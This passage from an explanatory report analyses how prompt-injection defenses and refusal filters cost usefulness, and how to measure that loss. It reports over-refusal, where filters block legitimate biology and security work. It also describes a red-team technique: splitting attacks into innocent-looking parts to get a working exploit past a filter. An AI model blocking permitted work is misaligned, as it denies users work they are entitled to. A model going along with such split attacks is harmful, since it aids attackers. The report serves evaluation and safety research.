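| DRIFT | Starts with a plan but can approve changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Tool Filter | Hides tools that seem irrelevant at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | Follows a fixed program | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. This confirms the mechanism, but the researchers chose tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, so the result doesn't show how common such tasks are. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation. In practice, an agent could show the user the landlord's email and wait for a new request, so the user would lose a minute instead of the whole task.

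Li and colleagues count only six tasks among AgentDojo's 97 that require this kind of replanning. An agent that failed all six and did as well as before on the rest would lose at most 6/97, or about 6 points, so the average could hide the loss of a whole type of work. The reason is that so few of the tasks require replanning, not that tasks are scored only as completed or not. AgentDyn scores tasks the same way, and the loss was easy to see in its results.

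### Planning for every possible screen

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) says that designs like CaMeL have been limited to simple settings with a small, well-defined set of actions. Foerster and colleagues tested a harder setting, where agents operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner can't see the screen, so it writes branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner the agent has to close. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran.

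The researchers report that the protected system kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This figure covers 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude agent could do, and a task counted as solved if any of five plans worked. With one plan per task, the system solved 28%. A user who can't tell which of five plans will succeed would get a success rate closer to 28%.

They also report an improvement of up to 19% for small open models. However, the protected agent used a stronger model as its planner and had three attempts at each task. With one attempt, it would score about 22% by the same counting method, slightly below the unprotected agent's 24.4%.

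Better instructions for the planner raised the number of tasks solved within three attempts from 11 to 35 out of 60, so much of the initial loss came from poor planning and was avoidable. Vague requests are still a problem. One task in the benchmark is only "Increase font here", and a planner that can't see what "here" refers to has to prepare for many possible documents.

### Labels that spread

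Information-flow control has a different problem, which security researchers call label creep. Once one piece of data is marked sensitive, everything derived from it is treated as sensitive too, and the system may block harmless actions. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how far labels spread when several agents share a task.

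They generated thousands of random tasks as graphs, in which each point is a tool call and each arrow means that one call needs another's result. They divided the calls among agents and marked some as sensitive. An agent that received sensitive information kept the label for the rest of the task. The researchers then measured

loss = tool calls that are sensitive or run by an agent with the label / all tool calls

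Some of this loss is unavoidable, because sensitive calls always count. To isolate the effect of how the agents are arranged, the researchers subtracted the loss in an ideal arrangement, where agents send results directly to whoever needs them, and called the remainder excess loss.

Excess loss grew as tasks went from 4 to 20 tool calls. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, it was about 5 percentage points when a central coordinator passed on all messages, 4 in a hierarchy and 3 in a ring. It was zero when every agent could contact every other. Loss was highest with a coordinator because once the coordinator has received a confidential file, it carries the file's label and spreads that label to the other agents through the messages it passes on.

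Using more agents reduced the loss because each has its own memory, but created more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents, such as a dedicated banking agent, also helped.

The simulation didn't run a language model, and none of its tasks could fail. A labelled call is one that a policy might block, but many labelled calls would go through, such as one that shows users their own bank balance. The 5-point figure is therefore not a 5-point drop in completed tasks. Gregory and colleagues define complexity as the number of tool calls, which makes a long payroll run more complex than a single question about whether to close a factory, although the payroll is much easier to check.

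### Hiding risky tools

Developers can also hide tools until the agent needs them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a method that reveals a risky tool only when the goal requires it and a trusted step has authorised it. If a user asks an agent to answer Dana's email about the budget, the tool for sending email stays hidden until the system has confirmed the recipient, so a malicious instruction in the email can't trigger it before then.

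At the default setting, the method completed every task in the researchers' own benchmark. In a test with seven language models, it used an average of 2,456 tokens per task, 17% more than the 2,101 used by a similar filter that ignored risk. The increase came from occasional extra steps to obtain authorisation. Risky calls under attack fell from 25% to zero.

The cost can be much higher at another setting. The method chooses a route to the goal by minimising

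score = number of steps + λ × total risk

where a high-risk tool adds 4 to the total risk and λ sets how much risk matters. Suppose a one-step route uses an unauthorised high-risk tool, while a safe route takes four steps. With λ at 0.5, the risky route scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and beats the safe route's 4. The method chooses the risky route, then blocks the tool, and the task fails. With the default λ of 2, the risky route scores 9 and the method chooses the safe one. In the benchmark, lowering λ to 0.5 blocked half of the tasks that needed authorisation.

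Full success at the default setting is also less impressive because Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks themselves. Each task has a goal that software can check, such as "email sent", and a known series of tools that leads to it. A request to find out why a trial's results look odd has no such goal and no known series of tools.

Showing a model less can also improve its work. A list of 100 tools takes up space and gives the model more chances to pick the wrong one. Iyer and Babu say that earlier methods for shortening the list improved reliability. Their main test couldn't detect such a gain because it used a fixed program instead of a language model, and that program completed every task even with all the tools visible. Removing irrelevant documents could help in the same way. A lawyer's assistant may answer a question about one contract better without seeing 40 others, as long as whoever removes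 them knows they are irrelevant.

### Context that shows a request is harmless

Hiding facts about users from a model could also make it refuse more often. A nurse's question about a fatal dose looks less suspicious beside a hospital medication chart, but a privacy filter might remove both the chart and her occupation.

Kim, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Context for Context-Aware LLM Inference*, trained a small model to write a note about the user's likely intent and the possible risks. The main model receives this note along with the request. In one example, a Llama model refused to answer a question about cocaine but answered it after receiving a note that the user was seeking low-risk information.

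The overall results are mixed. On XSTest, which contains both harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, the note had these effects:

| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.5% → 11.5% | 94.8% → 95.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.0% → 4.5% | 90.0% → 82.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.5% → 3.0% | 86.8% → 88.8% |

The main benefit was fewer harmful answers. GPT-4o's gain on harmless prompts was one prompt out of 250, and Llama-3-8B refused more of them than before. Llama-3.2-3B improved on both measures, but the researchers had used that model to train the note-writer.

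Kim and colleagues did not withhold context, and their notes drew only on the request itself, so the idea that hiding context causes over-refusal is an inference from their work. There is some support for it in the mental-health study discussed earlier, where models recommended a professional less often when a clinician asked than when a patient did. But stated credentials barely helped in the protein-design tests, and student cyber defenders who mentioned permission got more refusals. Context about users can prevent a refusal only if the model or filter takes it into account.

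### Is the loss larger on open-ended work?

There is good reason to expect a larger loss on subtle tasks, because nobody can list the relevant facts or actions in advance. Some designers openly accept this loss. Willison quotes a 2025 paper on protections against prompt injection, whose designs constrain agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

The same difficulty applies to personal information. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) propose a "data minimizer" that gives a temporary agent only the facts its task requires. They report that their system remains highly useful, but their worked example is planning a five-day trip, where the facts required, such as the dates and the budget, are fairly clear. If someone asks whether to accept a job abroad, the important fact may be a parent's illness that they mentioned in an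 email last year. An agent given only the salary and the local rents could produce fluent advice that ignores the illness, and the user might not realise that the agent lacked this information.

The available tests don't show whether this happens often. AgentDyn and the desktop tests measure whether an agent completed a task, and none of these studies had experts compare advice or research plans written with and without the hidden context. The losses also depend on the design and the model. DRIFT completed 30% of the tasks on which CaMeL completed none, and stronger models lost less on AssetOpsBench.

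How open-ended a task is also differs from how hard it is to grade. Paying the landlord's bill is easy to check, even though the agent couldn't plan it before reading the email. Advice on how to answer a letter from an estranged brother is very hard to grade, but CaMeL's plan has only two steps: fetch the letter and have the second model write the advice. That model sees the whole letter, so the advice should be about as good as it would be without the protection. If the user also wants the agent to search old emails for anything that explains the brother's tone, the planner has to choose the search terms without reading the letter.

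## How could the hidden losses be measured?

No single test would find every loss described so far. Benchmark scores miss poor advice, experts can judge only the answers they receive, and neither method counts users who gave up. A practical plan would combine paired tests, blind comparisons by experts, labelled samples of real requests and field experiments.

### Test the same model with and without the measure

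*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that AI companies should test how dangerous a model is both before and after adding safety measures. The first test shows what an attacker could do by getting around the measures, and the second shows whether the measures work. The paper found that most companies reported only one of the two. For example, Google published results only for Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards, while Anthropic published results only for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused. OpenAI published both for its o1 model.

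The proposal is about danger, but the same pair of tests can measure usefulness. A developer would give both versions the same legitimate tasks and publish both scores, along with

collateral loss in a domain = score without the measure − score with the measure

for each domain separately, since an average can hide a large loss in a small field.

When researchers compare a model with and without a safety measure, the version with the measure should be the deployed product, including its filters, fallbacks and standing instructions. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 rarely refuses benign requests on sensitive topics, but it tested the model without the extra safeguards it uses in production. The result therefore doesn't count the benign requests that a classifier would have blocked.

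Anthropic has published a suitable pair of scores for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap is about twice its own standard error if the samples are independent. Both models attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would give a clearer answer.

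The overall scores also don't show the fields where performance fell. If 10 of the 66 tasks were in computational biology and accounted for the whole loss, the average score on those tasks would have fallen by about 34 points (5.1 × 66/10), while the average on the other 56 would not have changed.

Developers also need to score blocked tasks consistently. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says in a footnote that Fable 5 received a zero on each task in AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, where a safeguard intervened. For Fable 5.1, an Opus model completed those tasks instead. The rise from 17.1% to 31.4% therefore reflects both a better model and a more generous scoring rule. Publishing the score under both rules would show the loss for users with a fallback model and for those without one.

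Comparing Fable with Mythos measures only the effect of the filters, because any damage from refusal training is in both models. To measure that damage, a developer needs a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. Anthropic says it has such versions during training, so it could test one on the same tasks as Fable and Mythos. The gap between its results and those of Mythos would estimate the loss from safety training.

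That estimate would be imperfect because the helpful-only version may differ from Mythos in other ways. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), the longer paper behind the proposal, points out that developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, so they may have to build a helpful-only version specially. In its experiments, Llama 3 models retrained to be helpful-only refused much less often and kept their scores on a multiple-choice chemistry test. This suggests that removing refusals needn't damage a model's knowledge, though the test is weak evidence about the quality of the model's advice.

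To measure what context gating loses, a developer can run an agent twice, once with limited access to documents and tools and once with full access, in a test environment where an attack can't do real harm. Data filtering is much more expensive to test because the developer has to train a second model from scratch.

### Have experts compare answers blind

Paired scores require a marking scheme. If the work has none, experts can read two answers to the same request and choose the better one without knowing which system wrote each.

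The best-known figure of this kind comes from Anthropic, whose scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses in molecular biology to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. That is odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. On the Elo scale, which chess players and some chatbot leaderboards use to rate competitors, it corresponds to a difference of

400 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 240 points

The figure gives a rough idea of how much worse the fallback's answers are, because flagged requests go to an Opus model instead of one with Mythos 5's weights. The scientists were therefore comparing roughly the answers a biologist would get without the filter to those a biologist gets with it. But Anthropic doesn't say which Opus models it used, and the fallback for biology has since changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. A preference rate also doesn't measure how much better the preferred answers were, so Mythos 5 could win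 80% of comparisons with answers that were only slightly better.

The judges were also employees of Anthropic, which sells both models, and some may have recognised Mythos 5's style. Anthropic doesn't state how many scientists took part or how many comparisons they made. If they made 50 comparisons and Mythos 5 won 40, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate would run from 67% to 89%, which is a lead of about 120 to 360 Elo points. The interval should be wider if a few people made most of the choices.

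A direct test would compare Mythos with Fable as customers receive it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the newest pair, from November 2026, are the same underlying model. Outside specialists could supply questions from their own work, and an independent group could remove names and formatting that might identify the model.

When no filter fires, both answers come from the same model, so the experts should compare only the flagged questions. Suppose the filters catch 20% of questions and Mythos wins 80% of those comparisons. If the other questions split evenly, Mythos's overall win rate is

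0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 50% = 56%

which looks like a trivial difference. The share of questions flagged and the win rate on flagged questions are more informative when reported separately.

To test whether the losses are concentrated in hard-to-evaluate tasks, the same experts should also compare answers to questions that are easy to grade. If they preferred the unfiltered answer 80% of the time on research plans but 55% of the time on textbook questions, that would support the claim. Using preference rates for both makes the results comparable.

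Expert opinion is often noisy, however. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training judged 10 pairs of research reports written by AI systems. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, when tossing coins would give 50%. Suppose one report in each pair really is better and each judge independently picks it with probability q. Then

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.58, so q = 0.7

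and a majority of five judges would be right about 84% of the time. Using several judges for each pair is clearly worth the expense. It won't help if the judges have different ideas of what good research is, because then there may be no better report to find.

Experts can also miss a loss that doesn't show in the answer. In an essay on automating AI alignment research, Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. For a safety measure, the process includes which model replied, whether a filter fired and which documents the model received. For example, a judge with the log could see that a privacy filter withheld an email about a parent's illness from a model advising on a job abroad.

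### How well do model judges agree with experts?

Model judges are cheaper than experts and often grade open-ended work with a rubric, a written list of criteria. Several studies have compared their grades with experts' grades. *PRBench* (2025) used expert-written rubrics for 101 professional tasks, *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 research ideas, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested answers to questions about culture.

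| Study | Work judged | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* | Professional tasks | Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| *InsightPro* | Research ideas | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Pairs of research reports | Share of verdicts | 68% | 58% |
| *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* | Task quality of answers on culture | Agreement score | 0.42 | 0.47 |

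Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rows use different measures, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but that is a modest standard when the experts disagree so much. *LexRubric* (2026) found a similar kappa of 0.59 between a model judge and three legal experts on open-ended legal tasks.

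Model judges agree less with people on subjective criteria. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, the same judges reached 88% of the human level of agreement on task quality but only 58% and 66% on two subjective rubrics. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested judges on research plans. The judges matched the majority of three experts 78% to 84% of the time on whether a plan met its requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on whether its execution was clear. In *InsightPro*, results were good except on soundness, the criterion on which the experts also agreed least. Model judges are therefore least reliable on the criteria where a hidden loss would be hardest to find by other means.

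The largest and least encouraging study is *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers rated AI-generated hypotheses about puzzles from their own papers, producing 25,139 usable sets of ratings. No model judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any criterion. The model judges gave nearly every hypothesis a moderately high score, while the scientists gave weak ones low scores. If a safety measure turned a strong hypothesis into a weak one, such a judge might give both about 7 out of 9 and record no loss.

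Those judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, are well behind current models. In *InsightPro*, agreement with experts rose from 0.43 for the weakest judge to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra, so a new judge might do better on the scientists' ratings too. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' preferences outperformed the best existing judges by up to 27% and exceeded the agreement between human reviewers. A developer could train a judge the same way, using preferences from its own blind comparisons.

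Clearer rubrics may not be enough to make model judges reliable. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model rewrote the parts of a rubric that five model judges disputed most. This increased agreement among the judges more than rewriting arbitrary parts did, but it didn't detectably change their agreement with experts. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that judges make many mistakes on long agentic tasks even with a detailed list of criteria, and that taking a majority vote brings diminishing returns.

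A sensible compromise is to let a model grade everything and have experts regrade a random sample. The sample reveals how often the judge errs, which allows a correction. Take the earlier example of a judge that passes 85% of good answers and 65% of adequate ones. A measured fall of 6 points implies a true fall of

6 / (0.85 − 0.65) = 30 points

The correction also multiplies the margin of error by five, and it works only if the judge errs equally often on both versions of the model.

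### Label a sample of real requests

To measure how often a filter interrupts ordinary work, a developer needs a random sample of real requests, not test questions, and domain experts to decide which requests are legitimate. If the experts label 400 requests as legitimate and the filter flagged 12 of them, the estimated false-positive rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7% to 5.2%.

That rate may still hide a heavy loss for a small group. If 20 of the 400 requests came from virologists and all 12 flagged requests were among those 20, the rate for virologists would be 60%, with an interval of about 39% to 78%. The sample should therefore include extra requests from fields where the filter is likely to flag them.

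The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are mistaken:

false-positive rate = legitimate requests flagged / all legitimate requests

share of flags that are mistaken = legitimate requests flagged / all requests flagged

Suppose a service receives a million biology requests and flags 50,000. Experts label 300 of the flagged requests and find that 240 (80%) are legitimate, which implies about 40,000 mistaken flags. They also label 300 unflagged requests and find that 297 (99%) are legitimate, which implies about 940,500 legitimate requests among the 950,000 unflagged. The false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that are flagged, is therefore about 4% (40,000 / 980,500), even though 80% of flags are mistaken. Estimating this rate requires labels for both flagged and unflagged requests.

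Each request needs two labels, one for whether it is legitimate and one for whether the developer meant to block it. Under Anthropic's narrower definition of a false positive, the rate could fall to zero even if every virologist still lost access. Because the experts can't know a user's intent, they can judge only whether someone in their field would plausibly send such a request for honest work. They should also report how often they disagree.

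Anthropic has done part of this measurement. It sampled cybersecurity traffic from two Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's. Using traffic from other models was a good choice, because those users had less reason to avoid words that trigger Fable's filters. Using a model to label the sessions was a weaker choice, because it may make errors on the same technical language that the filter does.

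Companies more often publish changes in the number of blocks, which are easier to count. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that blocks fell by about 55% between Fable 5.1 and its successor in Anthropic's early tests. They fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and about 40% in biology. Fewer blocks help users, but a filter can block fewer requests either by becoming more accurate or by letting more of everything through. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which makes better accuracy the more likely explanation.

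Anthropic's description of Fable 5.1 mixes up false positives and total interventions. One passage describes the improvement in cybersecurity as 60% fewer false positives, and another as about 60% fewer interventions per session. These would be the same if nearly all interventions were mistakes. Part of the drop also came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Allowing requests that were correctly blocked under the old rules helps users but doesn't make the filter more accurate.

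### Use field experiments to find what users don't report

A sample of requests can't include the questions people have stopped asking. A developer can detect some of this loss by randomly assigning users to the old filter or a new one and comparing the groups over the following weeks. The comparison has to include everyone in each group, even people who never send another question.

Some useful outcomes are already in ordinary logs:

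- how many users resend a blocked question in different words;
- how many abandon a task partway through;
- how many return the following month;
- how many biologists still ask about biology.

Users reword questions for many reasons, so the comparison group is essential. If 6% of users reword a question under the narrow filter and 10% do under the broad one, the broad filter probably accounts for the extra 4 percentage points. The difference doesn't show whether the reworded questions got good answers, and some of the users who reword questions may be attackers.

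Randomising by organisation is often better than randomising by user, because colleagues share advice about which questions get blocked. The test also needs enough affected users. Detecting a fall from 60% to 57% in the share who return takes about 4,200 users per group, by the formula for independent samples. A company may not have that many virologists among its users, and including unaffected users would dilute the effect.

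A developer shouldn't switch off protection against catastrophic misuse for a random half of the public. It can compare two filters that it already considers safe enough, but this measures only the difference between them, not the full loss from filtering.

Developers could use trusted access programs to measure the full loss for some users. Anthropic gives vetted biologists access to Mythos through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it has been expanding in stages. If it approved more applicants than it could admit at once, it could admit them in random order. Those still waiting would use Fable or whatever else they could find, so comparing them with those already admitted would show how much users lose in practice because of the restriction. The result would apply only to vetted applicants, who may gain more from the model than other biologists.

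Such an experiment could track results that take months to appear. Biologists in both groups could record which plans they carried out, which failed and how long the work took. Anthropic reports that an independent laboratory found support for one of Mythos 5's hypotheses, about a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. One success is not enough to estimate how often the model's hypotheses are right, but laboratories could test a random selection of hypotheses from Mythos and its fallback and compare how many hold up.

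Protein design would be an easier place to start. Anthropic sent Mythos 5.1's designs for 12 targets to outside organisations, and nearly 50% of the designs attached to their targets, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. If Opus 5 designed proteins for the same targets, the difference between the two success rates would measure what a diverted user loses, without the need for expert opinion.

Field experiments have produced little evidence so far. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran A/B tests, in which different users get different models. It analysed about 20,000 conversations per model on each of two products, but the published analysis covers emotions the models appeared to express, not the losses caused by safeguards. Anthropic did identify conversations where users had to correct repeated errors, so a similar analysis could probably find users who repeatedly reworded a blocked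 request.

Even a large experiment may not show whether advice got worse, because satisfied users may return without learning that a better answer was possible. Asking them two weeks later what they did would help a little, but many wouldn't reply, and those who did wouldn't know how different advice would have turned out.

### Protecting users' privacy

Real requests can contain medical histories, trade secrets and unpublished research. Anthropic logs all human access to the traffic it keeps for 30 days, but labelling requests by hand would still expose some of that material to more people. Developers could label only requests from a panel of users who give permission, but those users may do less sensitive work than people who refuse.

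Data arrangements that are good for privacy could also remove pharmaceutical companies and banks from any central sample, even though these are among the customers most likely to have difficult professional tasks. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores business customers' data on infrastructure the customers control, and by default the customers do any human review themselves. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data.

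Customers could do the labelling instead. A drug company's scientists, for example, could label a random sample of its requests and send the developer four counts: legitimate requests flagged, legitimate requests passed, harmful requests flagged and harmful requests passed. The developer could estimate both of the filter's error rates from these counts without seeing the requests. An outside auditor would have to check that every company used the same definitions, and very small groups would have to be combined so that the counts didn't identify anyone.

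### Would the results help attackers?

Publishing every test prompt with a note on whether it triggered a filter would help people probe the safeguards. In one outside test of Fable 5.1, testers split attacks into parts that each looked defensive or educational. In four sessions they obtained a working exploit, but only with help from a weaker model. Attackers who knew exactly which requests got through could plan such splits more easily.

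Average scores by domain reveal much less. Anthropic already says that Fable 5.1 redirects penetration testing, exploit generation and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Attackers can also see at once that a request was flagged when the fallback is visible. They would learn little more from a report that Fable scores 15 points below Mythos on legitimate network security tasks.

For dangerous capabilities, Bowen and colleagues propose that companies at least say publicly whether a model crosses set thresholds, and share full methods and results confidentially with government AI institutes, which would then write public summaries. A similar arrangement could work for losses in usefulness. A company could publish whether each domain's loss was under 5 points, 5 to 20 points or more than 20, while an institute checked the private prompts and exact scores. These bands would be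 too broad to show small changes between versions, and users couldn't check whether the prompts resembled their own work.

The helpful-only model is a greater danger than the published scores, because anyone who stole it would have a version without refusals. Bowen and colleagues recommend strict security and restricted access. The developer can let outside experts measure usefulness without giving them the model, by running their legitimate questions on its own computers and sending back the answers. An institute can check that the developer hasn't altered the answers or chosen which ones to send.

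## How should a loss that is hard to measure be weighed against the harm prevented?

Developers have to decide what to block long before anyone has measured what the block costs. A filter can't read intentions, so it has to treat requests that look alike in the same way, whether they come from honest users or attackers. For any such group of requests, the decision depends on three quantities:

- p, the chance that a request is malicious;
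- H, the expected harm from helping with a malicious request;
- B, the benefit that an honest user loses if the developer blocks the request.

### A rule for blocking

If the model answers, the expected harm per request is pH and the expected benefit is (1 − p)B. Blocking is the better choice when

pH > (1 − p)B

Adding pB to both sides gives p(B + H) > B, so the developer should block when

p > B / (B + H)

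Suppose an answer is worth $20 to an honest user, and helping an attacker causes an expected $10 million of harm. Blocking is then justified if the share of requests that are malicious exceeds 20 / 10,000,020, or about 2 in a million. If 10 of every million requests are malicious, the developer should block all million, even though 999,990 of them are honest.

Suppose the $20 covers only what the developer could easily count, such as time saved on looking things up, and the model's research ideas are worth another $180. B is then $200, and the threshold rises to about 20 in a million. With 10 malicious requests per million, the developer should answer. Blocking the million requests would prevent $100 million of harm but lose about $200 million of benefit, and the developer would count only $20 million of that loss.

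When H is far larger than B, the threshold is almost exactly B/H, so a developer who counts only a tenth of the benefit sets the threshold at a tenth of what it should be. The developer will still block a request for help with an obvious attack and answer a question about bread. The mistake changes the decision only for ambiguous requests that fall between the developer's threshold and the correct one. Much professional work in biology and security is in this range.

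### Sending the request to a weaker model

With a fallback, the honest user still gets some benefit and the attacker still gets some help, so only the differences count. If b and h are the benefit and harm from the weaker model's answer, the developer should divert a request when

p > (B − b) / ((B − b) + (H − h))

Continuing the example, suppose the weaker model's answer is worth $150 instead of $200 and would cause $4 million of expected harm instead of $10 million. The threshold for diverting is 50 / 6,000,050, or about 8 in a million. Refusing is better than diverting only above about 37 in a million, where the weaker model's expected harm exceeds its $150 benefit. At 10 in a million, the strong model's answer has a net value of about $100, the weaker model's answer has a net value of about $110, and a refusal is worth nothing.

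A hidden loss can badly distort this calculation. If the developer's tests don't detect the difference between the two models' answers, B − b appears to be zero, and so does the threshold. Diverting every request with any chance of being malicious then seems to have no downside.

An average over many tasks can give nearly the same impression. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by agents, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Fable's average includes tasks that never triggered a safeguard, but applying the rule requires the loss on the diverted tasks alone.

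A small difference between the models doesn't necessarily make a fallback worthwhile. On a test of designing proteins that attach to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, run without safeguards, scored 82.6%. If Opus 5.5 without safeguards were the fallback, an honest protein designer would lose little, but the switch might not hinder a malicious one much either. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, the gap was wider, at 76.3% against 67.6%, so a switch would hinder defenders more and might also prevent more harm.

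### The harm is at least as uncertain as the benefit

It would be a mistake to treat B as a guess and H as a known quantity. H depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker could do anyway:

H = (chance of success with help − chance without help) × damage if the attack succeeds

If an attack would do $10 billion of damage and the model raises its chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, H is $10 million. If the model raises the chance by only 0.01 points, H is $1 million, which shifts the threshold as much as a tenfold increase in B would. Nobody can run an experiment on real attacks to find out which figure is right.

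Capability tests narrow the uncertainty somewhat. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to build an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the kernel, or core, of Windows. An attacker with this help could strike before many companies had installed the fix. But a defender could use the same exploit to find out which machines to fix first, so the result raises both B and H.

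In biology, Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find elsewhere. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This is good evidence that p and H are above zero, but it doesn't quantify either. A state programme may also have its own specialists, in which case the model would help it less than it would help a small group.

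Estimating p is no easier when the threshold is a few in a million. If experts checked 300,000 requests and found no malicious ones, the developer could conclude only that p is probably below 10 in a million. The experts would also miss attackers who had disguised their purpose.

The uncertainties in B and H multiply. If B could be between $20 and $200 and H between $1 million and $100 million, the threshold could be between 0.2 and 200 in a million. A request with a 10-in-a-million chance of being malicious falls within that range, so the rule can't settle what to do about it. The rule can still show a developer which estimate to improve first. If experts are confident about H to within a factor of two but disagree about B by a factor of ten, money is better spent on a blind comparison of answers than on another attack exercise.

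When no one knows the size of the loss or of the harm prevented, one argument for strictness is that a catastrophe is permanent, while a developer can loosen a filter later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter. This argument is reasonable for the first weeks after a new model's release. It gets weaker with time, because a strict filter can also cause permanent losses, such as the death of a patient before a delayed medicine arrives. It also depends on the developer finding out when the filter is too strict.

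### A limited budget for safety

Few developers would accept every safety measure that passes such a test, because each one makes the product less competitive. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer who will give up only so much usefulness for safety and chooses the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can then either invent measures that reduce risk more for the same loss or persuade the developer to accept a larger loss.

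The model fits two situations. In the first, the developer shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but is under pressure to release, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. In the second, the developer cares less about the risk but will make concessions up to a limit, for instance because valued employees might resign. If those employees choose the concessions, they will ask for the ones that reduce risk the most within that limit.

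Redwood Research writes mainly about the risk that AI systems themselves act against human interests, but its reasoning also applies to misuse. The reasoning depends on the developer knowing how much usefulness each measure sacrifices. Suppose a broad filter and a more carefully trained classifier would prevent the same harm. The filter loses users 10 units of usefulness, but the developer can see only 2 of them. The classifier loses them 4 units, all visible because they take the form of slower answers. A developer trying to sacrifice as little usefulness as possible would choose the filter, and users would lose 10 units instead of 4.

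Redwood Research argues that the model no longer holds when outside pressure drives the developer's choices. A company responding to angry employees will look for the cheapest way to calm them, whether or not it reduces risk. External assessors concentrate on what they can justify to their audience. Legislators have to specify the required measures in advance, and they choose them partly based on what they can verify. In these cases, whether a developer adopts a measure depends much less on its safety value.

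The evidence that satisfies outsiders is usually easy to grade, so it may not reveal losses on hard-to-grade work. A company can show a regulator that its model refuses 99% of a set of harmful prompts. It would struggle to show that the model's advice on experiments is as good as before, and the regulator may not ask. A legal limit on total risk would avoid some of this distortion, since each company could meet it in whatever way harmed users least. Redwood Research considers such a limit implausible for the risk of AI takeover, because it expects companies to impose risks that regulators would find insane if they believed the estimates.

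### What happens when nobody sees the cost

A safety measure is easier to adopt when the loss it causes is invisible. Customers don't complain about the loss, and a sales team can't trace a lost contract to it. Anthropic, for example, said that hiding its limit on help with AI development allowed a quick launch.

The same invisibility makes the measure harder to correct. Fable 5's biology filter was visible, so users could point to specific questions it had wrongly caught. The pharmaphorum article *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers once they learned that this filter and the others sent users to an earlier model. Anthropic loosened the biology filter within two months, but it had always planned to refine it, so the complaints may have had little to do with the timing.

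The hidden limit lasted only two days because Anthropic had disclosed the policy in its system card, so the case doesn't show that hidden losses get corrected faster. People objected to the policy itself, though they couldn't say which answers it had weakened. If refusal training makes a model's advice slightly worse, there may be no disclosure to object to, because the developer doesn't know about the loss.

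The harm prevented is often invisible too, because an attack that never happens leaves no record. When users can see what they lose to a filter but not what it prevents, there is pressure to loosen it too far. In the case where B really is $20 and 10 requests in a million are malicious, the filter is justified because it prevents $100 million of harm at a cost of $20 million, but it also gives 999,990 honest people a legitimate reason to complain. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to whether a filter is worth keeping. Complaints are more useful for finding particular mistakes.

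### Spending heavily on the few riskiest tasks

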